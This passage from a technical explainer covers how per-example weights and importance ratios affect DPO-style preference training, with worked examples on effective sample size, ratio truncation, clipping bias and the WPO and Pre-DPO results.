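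Pan and colleagues tested this on four models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, each with a DPO-trained and a SimPO-trained reference. Pre-DPO outperformed the method that produced the reference in all eight cases on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, raising the length-controlled win rate by an average of 2.5 percentage points. On Arena-Hard, it gained 2.6 points on average, with a small loss in one case. Extra computation does not explain the improvement. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Instruct model, DPO reached an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 36.3% after one epoch (one pass through the data) and 35.2% after two, while Pre-DPO reached 39.3% with the same total computation as two epochs of DPO.

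The gain may not come from the weights alone, since a new reference also changes DPO's target policy. If both runs reached their exact optimum, the final policy would match the optimum of a single run with a weaker KL penalty, with β given by 1/β = 1/β₁ + 1/β₂. For the Instruct model, both runs used β = 0.05, equivalent to a single run at 0.025. A weaker penalty probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because Pan and colleagues also tried DPO with β at 0.01 and 0.005 and still found 0.05 best. Keeping the original reference and applying the second run's factors as fixed weights would separate the two effects.

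### One pair through a whole training run

The shrinking factor also limits what an added weight can do. The simplest case is a single pair under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Assume that the squared length of ∇m stays constant, and choose the unit of time so that it equals 1. Then

dm/dt = w · σ(−m) = w/(1 + e^m).

Starting from m = 0, this integrates to

m + e^m = 1 + wt.

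The left side grows linearly in weight multiplied by time, so a tenfold weight has the same effect as ten times as much training.

| Time t | m with weight 1 | m with weight 10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 2.18 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 4.57 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 6.90 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 9.21 | 1.3 |

Early on, m is about wt/2, which is proportional to the weight. Later the exponential dominates, and m is about log w + log t. The tenfold weight then adds a constant 2.3 to the margin. Because the margin keeps growing, it is only a third larger with the tenfold weight by the last row.

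The gap of 2.3 remains, and with β = 0.1 it means a difference of 23 in the log-ratio of the two responses' probabilities. But by then training has widened the log-ratio by 69 even without the added weight, so in both cases the rejected response has lost practically all its probability relative to the chosen one.

IPO behaves differently because its target is finite. Under gradient flow, a larger weight moves h toward 1/(2τ) faster, but h converges to that value for any positive weight, so the gap closes completely.

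### Networks that fit all their training data

Real pairs share parameters, so training on one affects the others. Once the margins are large, a pair with margin m and added weight w has a total weight of approximately w · e^(−m), which equals e^(−(m − log w)). Multiplying by w is like subtracting the constant log w from the pair's margin. This constant matters less as the margins grow, provided the model can increase all of them together. It can do so only if the data is separable, meaning that some setting of the parameters ranks every training pair correctly.

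Researchers first studied this effect in ordinary classifiers. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network on 5,000 cat and 5,000 dog images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256 and measured the share of test images that the network labelled as dogs. Early in training this share followed the weights. After 1,000 epochs it had no clear relationship with them. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image's label, about the same as the 78% agreement between models that differed only in their random starting point. (The first figure combines nine runs per weighting by majority vote, which probably raises it a little.)

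The effect also faded when Byrd and Lipton used the Adam optimizer and when they flipped 5% of the training labels. The flipped labels made the true classes inseparable, but the network could still fit every training example. They also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. Fine-tuning BERT usually takes three or four epochs, but under the most extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle.

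Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain these results with a proof for linear models. On separable data, gradient descent makes the parameters grow without limit, while their direction approaches the maximum-margin solution, the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for parameters of a given length. That solution depends on which examples are in the data and not on their weights, provided the weights are positive and bounded. After t steps, the distance from it is at most proportional to

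[log n + KL(p ‖ w) + M] / (γ log t).

Here n is the number of examples, γ is the largest value the smallest margin can take, and M bounds the weights. The distribution p gives each example's contribution to the maximum-margin solution, and w contains the weights scaled to sum to one. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they affect how fast training converges but not the solution it reaches. Convergence is very slow whatever the weights, because halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 100 to 10,000.

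The KL term is smallest when the weights match p, which favours the hardest examples. Pre-DPO instead emphasizes pairs that the policy finds easy to learn. These findings are compatible because Xu and colleagues measure how quickly a model approaches the maximum-margin solution, while Pan and colleagues measure the quality of responses to new prompts, which fitting the hardest pairs may not improve.

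Xu and colleagues find that the weights change the solution when the data are not separable. The one-parameter policy that Gopalan and colleagues trained on three responses is one such case, since no value of the parameter ranks all three pairs correctly. Conflicting labels on the same pair also make a dataset inseparable. But if each pair has one label and the model can fit them all, every residual shrinks toward zero on its own, and even a weight that depends on the label loses its influence on the direction. The policy may still be wrong, because it has fitted the mistaken labels as well as the correct ones.

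Some kinds of regularization can keep the weights' effect from fading completely. An L2 penalty discourages large parameters, so the margins stop growing and the weights keep affecting the balance among examples. Byrd and Lipton found that it restored part of the weighting effect, but the size of the effect then depended on the penalty's strength as well as the weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, does not limit the size of the parameters and did not restore the effect. Batch normalization, which rescales the activations inside a network, preserved some of it, though Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain why. DPO's penalty strength β does not prevent the fading when each pair has a single label, because the loss still falls as the margin grows.

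Stopping early also preserves the effect, because the weights have not yet had time to fade.

### Why weighting can help early in training

A weight that doesn't change the final solution can still change the order in which a model learns. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) analyses this in a two-layer linear model with a squared loss. Half the classes are majority classes, each with R times as many examples as a minority class. The model first learns to distinguish the majority classes from each other, then majority from minority classes, and finally the minority classes from each other.

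Zhao and Thrampoulidis measure the delay as the time between the first and last of these steps, divided by the time of the first. Without weights, the delay is √R − 1. With weights inversely proportional to the square root of each class's frequency, it is

√2 · √(R + 1)/(√R + 1) − 1,

which never exceeds √2 − 1, or about 0.41. At R = 100, weighting reduces the delay from 9 to 0.29. Both versions reach the same solution, but if training stops between the first and last steps, the unweighted model has learned little about the minority classes.

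The same formulas imply that weights inversely proportional to the frequency itself would overcorrect, making this model learn the distinctions among minority classes before those among majority classes.

A small experiment with handwritten digits shows a similar pattern. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a convolutional network on 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of two others. Without weights, the network separated the two common digits by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to frequency, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. The full correction did not make this network learn the rare digits first, so the linear model is a better guide to the general pattern than to the exact weight.

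### What carries over to preference training

DPO has the same logistic loss as these classifiers. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, show that DPO also tends toward a maximum-margin solution if the policy can fit every pair and the margins change linearly with the parameters. Large models may not satisfy the second assumption throughout training.

Sasaki and Sato also measured how quickly the built-in factor becomes uneven. They added up σ(−m) for each of 1,000 pairs during training and calculated the share of the total that came from the top 10% of pairs. An even distribution would give 10%.

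| Model | After epoch 1 | After epoch 2 | After epoch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 11.8% | 41.8% | 52.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 11.2% | 39.9% | 43.8% |

During the first epoch, the built-in factor was almost equal across pairs. By the end of the third, a tenth of the pairs accounted for about half of its sum over all pairs. The much smaller GPT-2 models took hundreds of epochs to reach a similar concentration, so the number of epochs alone does not determine when the change occurs.

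DPO and reward models usually train for only one or two epochs, so added weights probably still have much of their effect when training stops. Pan and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both used one epoch for preference optimization. In a single epoch, each pair contributes one gradient, which its weight scales directly. The effect can still weaken during the epoch if learning from earlier pairs widens the margins of similar later ones. The fading should begin sooner with more epochs, a larger learning rate or a larger β.

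This is an inference from separate findings. Byrd and Lipton varied the weights outside preference training, and Sasaki and Sato studied DPO without added weights. A direct test would train DPO with several sets of weights and compare the policies after each epoch until they fit nearly all the pairs.

In on-policy reinforcement learning, a prompt's weight continues to scale the updates as long as its responses have nonzero advantages. The weight does not fade as it does in DPO, because advantages come from the rewards of newly sampled responses rather than from how well the policy fits a stored label. Iterative DPO is an intermediate case. If the developer resets the reference to the current policy before each round, every new pair starts with a factor of 0.5.

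### Separating weights from step size

Weights that still have an effect when training stops complicate experiments, because a weighted run may do better simply by training less. If a method gives pairs weights between 0 and 1 that average 0.5, and the weights are unrelated to the size of the gradients, the average update under plain gradient descent is roughly halved. If ordinary DPO performs best halfway through an epoch and then gets worse, giving every pair a weight of 0.5 would improve the result at the end of the epoch without distinguishing between pairs. Weights that fall during training act like a declining step size and can produce an early-stopping effect, as in IS-DPO, an importance-weighted form of DPO.

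Adam largely removes this problem when every weight is multiplied by the same constant. It divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Halving every weight halves both the numerator and the denominator, so the update stays almost the same. The effects don't fully cancel if the gradients are small enough for Adam's stabilizing constant to matter, or if the developer clips large gradients before passing them to Adam. They also don't cancel if the training loss includes an unweighted term, because halving the preference weights changes the balance between the two terms.

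Adam preserves relative weights. Within a batch, a pair with a weight of 3 still contributes three times as much to the gradient as an otherwise identical pair with a weight of 1. A batch with larger weights than the batches around it also contributes more to the running average of the gradient.

A fair comparison should start by dividing each weight by the average over the whole dataset. If half the pairs have a weight of 0.2 and half have a weight of 0.6, the new weights are 0.5 and 1.5. Dividing by each batch's average instead is riskier when batches are small. With one pair per batch, it turns every weight into 1, which removes the weighting. For weights that change with the policy, a running average over many batches avoids most of this problem.

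Even with an average weight of 1, weighting can change the size of the updates, because the larger weights may fall on pairs with larger gradients. The developer should therefore also tune the learning rate separately for the weighted and unweighted methods, with the same number of trials, and compare them at several points in training. The best β can differ too. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, it was between 0.005 and 0.05 for DPO and between 0.05 and 0.2 for Pre-DPO, so comparing them at one shared value could have been misleading.

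Another control is to shuffle the weights among the pairs. This keeps their average and spread but breaks the link between each pair and its weight, so any remaining benefit must come from something other than which pairs get more weight. *GAW-PO* (2026) reports a similar control for weights on individual tokens. The method reduces the weight of tokens in the rejected response when their gradients agree with preferred behaviour. Random or uniform weights with the same average did worse, which is evidence that the gain did not come only from a smaller penalty on rejected responses. Across the β values tested, standard DPO did best at about 0.02 and lost almost all its performance at the lowest. GAW-PO did best at 0.002, where it beat DPO's best result at any β.

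## Importance weights, their variance, and the bias from limiting them

Developers choose most per-example weights by judgement, but the probabilities of two policies determine the importance ratio. The ratio lets a developer use responses from a behaviour policy μ to estimate the average loss, reward or gradient on responses from a different target policy π, usually the current policy.

### The importance-sampling identity

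For a prompt x, write w(y) = π(y|x)/μ(y|x) for the importance ratio, and let f(y) be any quantity that depends on the response, such as its reward. The average of f over the target policy's responses is

Σ π(y|x) · f(y) = Σ μ(y|x) · w(y) · f(y).

The right-hand side is the average of w · f over the behaviour policy's responses. The identity follows from multiplying and dividing each term by μ(y|x). This requires μ(y|x) to be positive wherever π(y|x) · f(y) is not zero, which is called the support condition. If the target policy gives a response a probability of 0.2 and the behaviour policy never produces it, the weighted average leaves out 0.2 times that response's reward, however many samples the developer collects.

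Setting f to 1 shows that the ratios average exactly 1 over the behaviour policy's responses, provided the behaviour policy can produce every response the target policy can. The weight of 5 on coding prompts in the earlier example (50% divided by 10%) is the same ratio applied to prompts.

For a preference pair, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the probability of the whole record as a product of four factors: the probability of the prompt, of each response, and of the label. The prompt and label factors are the same under both policies and cancel, which leaves

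w(pair) = w(y⁺) · w(y⁻).

This weight does not depend on which response won, so it passes the residual test if one model in the class fits every pair. If no model does, the weight moves the fitted model toward the one that training on the target policy's own pairs would give.

Language models formally meet the support condition, since a softmax gives every token a positive probability. Sampling software can violate it by discarding unlikely tokens, as top-p sampling does. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) note in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the sampler must then report the probabilities it actually sampled from, or the denominator of the ratio is wrong. The denominator is unknown for public datasets whose responses came from unknown models.

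### Other weights that share the name

Researchers also use "importance weighting" for weights that mark some examples as more informative. Kimura and Hino include the focal loss, which multiplies an example's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the model's probability for the recorded label, so examples that the model already gets right count less. This weight isn't a ratio of target to behaviour probabilities, so we can't use the identity to determine what the weighted average estimates. The weight also depends on the recorded label, which shifts the fitted probabilities. With γ = 1 and the weight held constant in the gradient, a response that wins 60% of its comparisons gets a fitted probability of 55%.

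Active learning can look similar, but its weights do follow from the identity. The learner selects examples for labelling with known probabilities, favouring informative ones, and then weights each selected example by the inverse of its probability to correct for the uneven selection.

Other weights indicate how reliable each label is. A confidence score used this way is also not derived from a mathematical identity. Kimura and Hino describe an exact correction for random label errors at a known rate, but it is not a per-example weight in the usual sense. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the loss for the recorded label minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite label. No non-negative weight on the recorded label alone can reproduce that.

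### Effective sample size

An unbiased estimate can still be useless if a few examples have nearly all the weight. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²,

where both sums run over the examples. Four equal weights give 4, and weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0 give 1. If half the pairs have a weight of 3 and half a weight of 1, the ESS is 80% of the number of pairs, which matches the 25% increase in variance found earlier for that case. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes the consequence for reinforcement learning: noise in the gradient averages out as if the batch contained only ESS responses.

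In a large sample, the ESS divided by the number of examples approaches 1 divided by the average of w². That average equals 1 plus the variance of w, which is the chi-square divergence between the policies. According to *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020), a sample much larger than the average of w² guarantees accurate estimates of any bounded quantity.

The ESS does not depend on f, so it is only a rule of thumb for any particular estimate. It can also be misleadingly high if the sample happens to miss the largest ratios.

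### Why long responses are hard

The ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Suppose this log ratio has a normal distribution with mean m and variance v over the behaviour policy's responses. The average of w is then exp(m + v/2). It must equal 1, so m = −v/2. The average of w² is exp(2m + 2v), which is exp(v), and the effective share is therefore

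exp(−v).

If the tokens contribute independently, v grows in proportion to response length, so the effective share shrinks exponentially. *VESPO* (2026) argues that whole-response ratios are impractical without some limit because their variance grows exponentially with length.

If the variance is 0.01 per token, a typical token's probability differs by about 10% between the policies. A 200-token response then has a v of 2 and an effective share of 13.5%. A pair of such responses has a v of 4 and a share of 1.8%, so 10,000 pairs count as about 183 pairs from the target policy. A pair of 1,000-token responses has a v of 20, and it would take 485 million such pairs to match a single pair from the target policy.

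The normal model also shows where the useful pairs are. The log ratio is centred on −v/2 for pairs from the behaviour policy and on +v/2 for pairs from the target policy, a gap of √v standard deviations. When v is 4, about 2.3% of the behaviour policy's pairs lie beyond the target policy's centre. When v is 20, about four in a million do, so a dataset of 10,000 pairs probably has none.

A second measure of the required sample size is less pessimistic. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that accurate estimation generally takes about exp(KL) samples, where KL is the divergence of the target policy from the behaviour policy. In the normal model KL is v/2, so the threshold is about 7 pairs for v = 4, compared with 55 by the chi-square measure. For v = 20 the figures are 22,000 and 485 million. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains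 that the two measures differ because KL averages the logarithm of the weights, which dampens rare and very large ones, while the chi-square divergence averages their squares. The KL figure can never exceed the chi-square figure, and the gap between them has no upper limit. Passing the KL threshold doesn't give much precision, though. Beyond it, the error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many samples.

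Real ratios tend to have heavier tails than the normal model. Li and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 on samples from a frozen copy of its initial weights. The effective share of the ratios fell below one half at step 11, three steps earlier than the normal model predicted. At that step, the gap between the importance-weighted run and on-policy training first exceeded the gap between two separate on-policy runs.

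The ratio's variance can be infinite. For policies that draw a number from a normal distribution, this happens if the target policy's variance is at least twice the behaviour policy's (*Sample complexity of variance-reduced policy gradient*, 2026). A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible responses, so the ratio's variance is finite, but it can be so large that being finite makes no practical difference.

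### Five ways to limit the ratios

All the common remedies add some bias, and all except self-normalization make the weights more equal. To compare them exactly, suppose the behaviour policy produces responses A to E with equal probability, and their ratios are 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 1 and 3. E earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The target policy produces E 60% of the time, so its true average reward is 0.60.

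| Weight | Weights on A to E | Effective share | Average estimate | Variance, one example | Average estimate after self-normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Full ratio | 0.10, 0.40, 0.50, 1, 3 | 48% | 0.60 | 1.44 | 0.60 |
| Truncated at 2 | 0.10, 0.40, 0.50, 1, 2 | 59% | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Power of 1/2 | 0.32, 0.63, 0.71, 1, 1.73 | 77% | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
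| Relative ratio, λ = 1/2 | 0.18, 0.57, 0.67, 1, 1.50 | 76% | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Geometric mean, 10 tokens each | 0.79, 0.91, 0.93, 1, 1.12 | 99% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

The last column divides each set of weights by its average and gives the value that the estimate approaches in a large sample.

**Truncation** replaces w with min(w, M). For a non-negative f, this lowers the estimate by the average of max(w − M, 0) · f. Here only E's ratio exceeds the cap of 2, so the estimate falls by (3 − 2)/5 = 0.20. Truncation also keeps the average squared weight at or below M, however far apart the policies are. It reduces the mean squared error from 0.144 to 0.104 with 10 examples, but raises it from 0.014 to 0.046 with 100. The partial weight of 3 in the coding example shows the same pattern.

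Capping the weights can also bias learning toward actions the behaviour policy already picks often. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) gives an example with 100 actions whose expected rewards fall steadily from 0.1 for action 1 to 0.001 for action 100. The behaviour policy picks action 50 in 95% of cases and spreads the rest evenly over the other actions. A policy that always picks action 1 has a ratio of 1,980 whenever that action appears in the data. With a cap of 100, its average estimated reward is 0.005 instead of 0.1. A policy that always picks action 50 has a ratio close to 1 when that action appears, so its estimate stays at the true value of 0.051. A learner that maximizes the capped estimate therefore picks action 50, the behaviour policy's most frequent action.

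Truncation also causes a problem if the developer differentiates through it. The function min(w, M) is flat above M, so responses with w > M contribute no gradient. PPO clipping deliberately removes some gradients in this way. If the developer instead treats the truncated ratio as a constant multiplier, these responses still contribute, with a weight of M.

In 2000, Shimodaira proposed **raising w to a power** α between 0 and 1. This shrinks large ratios and increases small ones without a sharp cut-off. In the normal model, the effective share becomes exp(−α²v). With α = 1/2 and v = 4, 10,000 pairs count as about 3,679 instead of 183.

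*Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues, 2026) proves that w^α, divided by its average for the prompt, is the exact importance ratio for a policy proportional to π^α · μ^(1−α), which lies between the behaviour policy and the target. The bias is therefore the difference in expected reward between this intermediate policy and the target. In the table, the intermediate policy produces E 39% of the time, equal to the self-normalized estimate. For rewards no larger than R in absolute value, the bias is at most R times the square root of the chi-square divergence of the intermediate policy from the target. In this example, the bound is 0.55 and the actual bias is 0.21.

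Their method, TETPO, sets α separately for each prompt, using the largest power that keeps the ESS above a fixed fraction of the group size. In the normal model with v = 4, keeping the ESS at half the group size would require α of about 0.42. The researchers tested TETPO on responses from a policy 32 updates old. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 44.4% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 42.3% for the best alternative. A 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model averaged 18.5%, compared with 16.2%. The alternatives also differ in how they normalize or discard samples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the power.

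Ackermann and colleagues use a far smaller power, 0.001, together with a relative ratio in their language-model experiments. Even without the relative ratio, this power reduces a ratio of one million to 1.014, so very little weighting remains.

Aouali's alternative applies the power only to the denominator, giving π/μ^α. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bias is at most the average of 1 − μ^(1−α) under the target policy. In image-classification tasks recast as logged decisions, α of about 0.7 worked best when the behaviour policy was mediocre, and values near 1 also did well when it was good. The bound is weak for long text, because if a response has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ under the behaviour policy, even α = 0.99 allows a bias of up to 0.9.

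**The relative ratio**, due to Yamada and colleagues, puts a mixture of the two policies in the denominator:

π / [(1 − λ)μ + λπ] = w / (1 − λ + λw).

This weight cannot exceed 1/λ, so λ = 1/2 gives the same ceiling as truncation at 2, but the weight approaches it smoothly. The formula would be exactly right if the data came from the mixture. Because they come from μ alone, it gives too little weight to responses that are more likely under the target policy than under μ, and too much to those that are less likely. In the table, the ratio of 3 falls to 1.5 and the ratio of 0.1 rises to 0.18. Kimura and Hino note that this formula is also more numerically stable than raising the ratio to a power, which requires computing the full ratio first.

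**Self-normalization** divides by the sum of the weights in the sample instead of the number of examples:

Σ w · f / Σ w.

The estimate is then a true weighted average, so it cannot fall outside the range of the observed values. Its bias shrinks in proportion to one over the sample size, so this remedy, unlike the others, converges to the right answer when applied to the full ratio. For the five responses, it reduces the large-sample variance per example from 1.44 to 0.39.

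In the earlier coding example, self-normalization with the full weights of 5 for coding prompts and 0.56 for chat prompts gives an average estimate of 0.38 from 10 examples, below the true value of 0.50. But its mean squared error is lower, at 0.101, compared with 0.225 without self-normalization and 0.121 with the partial weight of 3. With 100 examples, the error is below 0.01, compared with 0.023 without self-normalization.

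Self-normalization helps by removing the noise from a total weight that happens to be too high or too low. That noise matters only if the average of f is far from zero. A policy gradient with a baseline often has an average that is small compared with the individual terms, so the gain there should be smaller. Self-normalization doesn't change the relative weights, so the ESS stays the same and one enormous ratio still dominates. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues normalize their power weights within each prompt's group of responses, because dividing by one total for the whole batch would also change how much each prompt counts.

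**The per-token geometric mean** replaces w with w^(1/T), where T is the number of tokens, so the exponent shrinks as the response gets longer. GSPO, a reinforcement-learning method that clips ratios for whole responses, uses it to keep long responses from having extreme ratios. For 200 tokens with a variance of 0.01 each, it raises the effective share from 13.5% to 99.995%. Almost all the correction disappears along with the variance, as the table shows for 10 tokens.

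The length dependence adds its own bias. Suppose the target policy gives every token a probability 1% higher than the behaviour policy does. The true ratio is 2.7 for a response of 100 tokens and 145 for one of 500, but the geometric mean is 1.01 for both. *VESPO* also objects that responses with identical per-token statistics receive identical weights even though their true ratios differ. Responses with the same true ratio can also receive different weights. If the true ratio is 3, the weight is 1.12 for a response of 10 tokens and 1.01 for one of 100.

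### How much bias clipping leaves

Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, bound the bias in the policy gradient when a developer clips each token's ratio to the range from 1 − c to 1 + c. Unlike truncation, this also raises ratios that are too small. Let A be the largest possible size of the advantage and G the largest possible length of ∇ log π for one token. The bias is then at most

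A · G · average over contexts of Σ max(|π(y|x) − μ(y|x)| − c · μ(y|x), 0),

where x now includes the tokens so far and the sum runs over possible next tokens y.

A token adds no bias if the ratio between the two policies is within c of 1, because clipping leaves that ratio unchanged. For other tokens, only the amount by which the ratio falls outside this range counts toward the bound on the bias. With c = 0, every ratio becomes 1, and the bound is the same as with no correction. As c grows, the bound falls, and it reaches zero once the range includes every ratio.

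The five responses can stand in for five possible tokens. With c = 0.5, the ratios 0.1, 0.4 and 3 fall outside the range by 0.4, 0.1 and 1.5. Each token has a behaviour probability of 0.2, so the probability-weighted sum of these distances is 0.40. The same argument bounds the error in the average reward, which is actually 0.30 here because clipping reduces E's weight from 3 to 1.5.

Wu and Xu also measured the bias when the policies differ only slightly. They ran the same weights of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Instruct model in two programs, sampling at lower numerical precision and scoring at 32-bit precision. The table gives the bias as a percentage of the gradient's size.

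| Sampling program | Ratios more than 0.20 from 1 | No correction | c = 0.10 | c = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM engine, 16-bit (BF16) | 0.23% | 3.08% | 0.57% | 0.05% |
| Simulated 8-bit weights (FP8) | 10.65% | 11.42% | 8.18% | 5.47% |

A clip width of 0.20 removes nearly all the bias in the first case but only about half in the second, where one token in ten has a ratio outside the range. The experiment covered only the first token of each answer to 500 short prompts. It used a fixed, artificial advantage and the gradient with respect to the model's output scores, not its parameters.

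The same clip width affects a much larger share of whole-response ratios than of token ratios. In the normal model with a variance of 0.01 per token, about 5% of token ratios lie outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2, compared with about 91% of whole-response ratios for responses of 200 tokens.

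## Reweighting offline pairs to imitate the current policy

Most public preference datasets contain responses that the model being trained did not write. UltraFeedback, for example, has about 63,000 pairs from models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. An importance ratio would correct for this, but its denominator is the probability the original model gave each response, which developers cannot look up for GPT-4. Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) leaves out the denominator and weights each pair by its probability under the current policy. A later method, IS-DPO, keeps the denominator but uses the reference policy's probability instead.

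### The resampling argument for WPO

Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, start from a thought experiment. Draw a prompt from the dataset, sample two responses from the current policy, and look the pair up in the dataset. If it is there, keep it with its label. Otherwise discard it. After enough draws, each pair in the dataset will have appeared in proportion to

π(y⁺|x) · π(y⁻|x).

Running DPO on the surviving pairs is therefore the same, on average, as running it on the original dataset with each pair weighted by this product. WPO skips the sampling and applies the weight directly, treating it as a constant when computing the gradient. Like a pair's importance ratio, this weight passes the residual test if one policy fits every pair. Otherwise, it moves the compromise toward pairs the current policy is likely to produce.

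The raw product of token probabilities is unusable as a weight for long text. Suppose two 200-token responses have average log-probabilities of −0.5 and −0.6 per token. Their probabilities are e^(−100) and e^(−120), so the first would count 485 million times as much as the second. WPO instead uses the geometric mean of each response's token probabilities, which is 0.61 for the first and 0.55 for the second. These weights are manageable, but they no longer match the thought experiment, because the first response now counts only 1.1 times as much as the second.

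Token probabilities also depend on how predictable the text is. Where ten next tokens are equally likely, any token the policy picks has a probability of only 0.1, so even a response that the policy wrote itself can get a low weight. Zhou and colleagues tried two corrections. Greedy alignment divides each token's probability by that of the most likely token at that point. Sampled alignment, the default, divides it by

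Σ π(v)²,

where v runs over the possible next tokens. This is the average probability of a token that the policy would sample there. Both corrections give each of the ten equally likely tokens a value of 1. Where the policy has two options with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is 0.82, so sampled alignment gives them values of 1.10 and 0.12.

Sampled alignment was meant to give every response from the current policy a weight of 1, but it only approximates this and still somewhat favors predictable text. When a long response consists entirely of such 0.9-or-0.1 choices, a typical sample from the policy has a weight of 0.88, while a response that always takes the more likely token has a weight of 1.10.

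### Results on UltraFeedback and hybrid data

Zhou and colleagues trained two models with DPO and WPO, using five random seeds for each. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, with standard deviations across seeds.

| Data | Model | DPO | WPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy | Mistral 7B | 20.6% ± 0.7 | 24.4% ± 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Off-policy | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 28.2% ± 0.5 | 33.8% ± 1.3 | 5.6 |
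| Hybrid | Mistral 7B | 37.9% ± 1.2 | 42.0% ± 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Hybrid | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 44.2% ± 1.2 | 45.8% ± 1.3 | 1.6 |

The off-policy data are the UltraFeedback pairs. For the hybrid data, the researchers sampled five responses per prompt from the initial model, added one from GPT-4 Turbo, and had GPT-4 Turbo score all six. The gain is more than four standard errors in the first three rows and about two in the last. If WPO corrects a mismatch, the gain should shrink when the data already include the model's own responses. It does for Llama 3 but not for Mistral.

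Alignment accounts for much of the effect. On Mistral with off-policy data, WPO reached 22.0% without alignment, 23.0% with greedy alignment and 24.4% with sampled alignment. The weights also raised IPO from 25.0% to 29.4%. SimPO barely changed, from 21.5% to 21.9%, while KTO, which learns from single responses instead of pairs, rose from 14.9% to 21.1%. The unweighted SimPO and KTO figures come from models that other teams trained, so those two comparisons don't isolate the effect of the weights.

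WPO does not rescale its weights to average 1, so a weighted run might do better simply because it trains less. An experiment by Zhou and colleagues partly addresses this. They trained Mistral for five epochs and evaluated it after each one. DPO's results fell sharply after the second epoch, while WPO's held steady. DPO's best epoch on AlpacaEval 2 was still below WPO, so stopping DPO at the end of an earlier epoch would not have matched WPO. Stopping partway through the first epoch might have, but the experiment did not test this.

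The improvement did not extend to other skills. On the OpenLLM leaderboard, six tests of knowledge and reasoning, WPO averaged 0.2 to 1.4 points below DPO in all four settings. The largest single drop was in grade-school mathematics, where Llama 3 trained on hybrid data scored 75.1% with DPO and 66.7% with WPO.

### Chosen and rejected responses play different parts

Zhou and colleagues also tried weighting each pair by only one of its two responses. Using only the rejected response's weight did about as well as the full product, while using only the chosen response's weight always did worse than WPO and, in most settings, worse than plain DPO. They conclude that resembling the policy's own output matters more for rejected responses than for chosen ones.

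Another possible explanation is that a one-sided weight depends on the label and so changes the reward that DPO fits. Weighting by the chosen response adds log w(y) to that reward, which favours text to which the policy already assigns high probability, while weighting by the rejected response subtracts log w(y). At the β of 0.01 used in these experiments, the difference between weights of 0.61 and 0.55 would eventually shift the margin by 10. Runs of one or two epochs probably stop well before that, but the two variants would already be shifting it in opposite directions.

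Zhou and colleagues also used WPO to compare different sources of responses. Hybrid data gave the best results for both Llama 3 and Mistral. On-policy data beat off-policy data for Llama 3, but off-policy data was slightly better for Mistral, which they attribute to the poor quality of Mistral's own samples. Resemblance to the current policy is therefore not the only thing that matters. A stronger model's response can contain something the policy would rarely produce, and WPO tends to give such responses less weight.

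### A probability is not an importance ratio

Ackermann and colleagues object that WPO's weight is only the numerator of an importance ratio, so it corrects the mismatch only if the behaviour policy gave every response the same probability, which no useful language model does. They add that assuming equal probabilities may be reasonable when the behaviour policy is unavailable.

The thought experiment seems to contradict them, because it derives the weight without assuming anything about the behaviour policy. To see where the two accounts differ, suppose every response to a prompt is either formal or informal, and each style has the same very large number of equally likely wordings. The behaviour policy writes formally 90% of the time and the current policy 50% of the time. Every wording then has the same probability under the current policy, so WPO gives every pair the same weight.

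| Weight | Both formal | One of each | Both informal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Current policy's probability (WPO) | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Full importance ratio | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Pairs sampled from the current policy | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The thought experiment keeps a sampled pair only if the dataset contains it. The dataset contains 81 times as many formal pairs as informal ones, so the resampled data inherit that imbalance. Dividing each pair's weight by its probability under the behaviour policy removes the imbalance.

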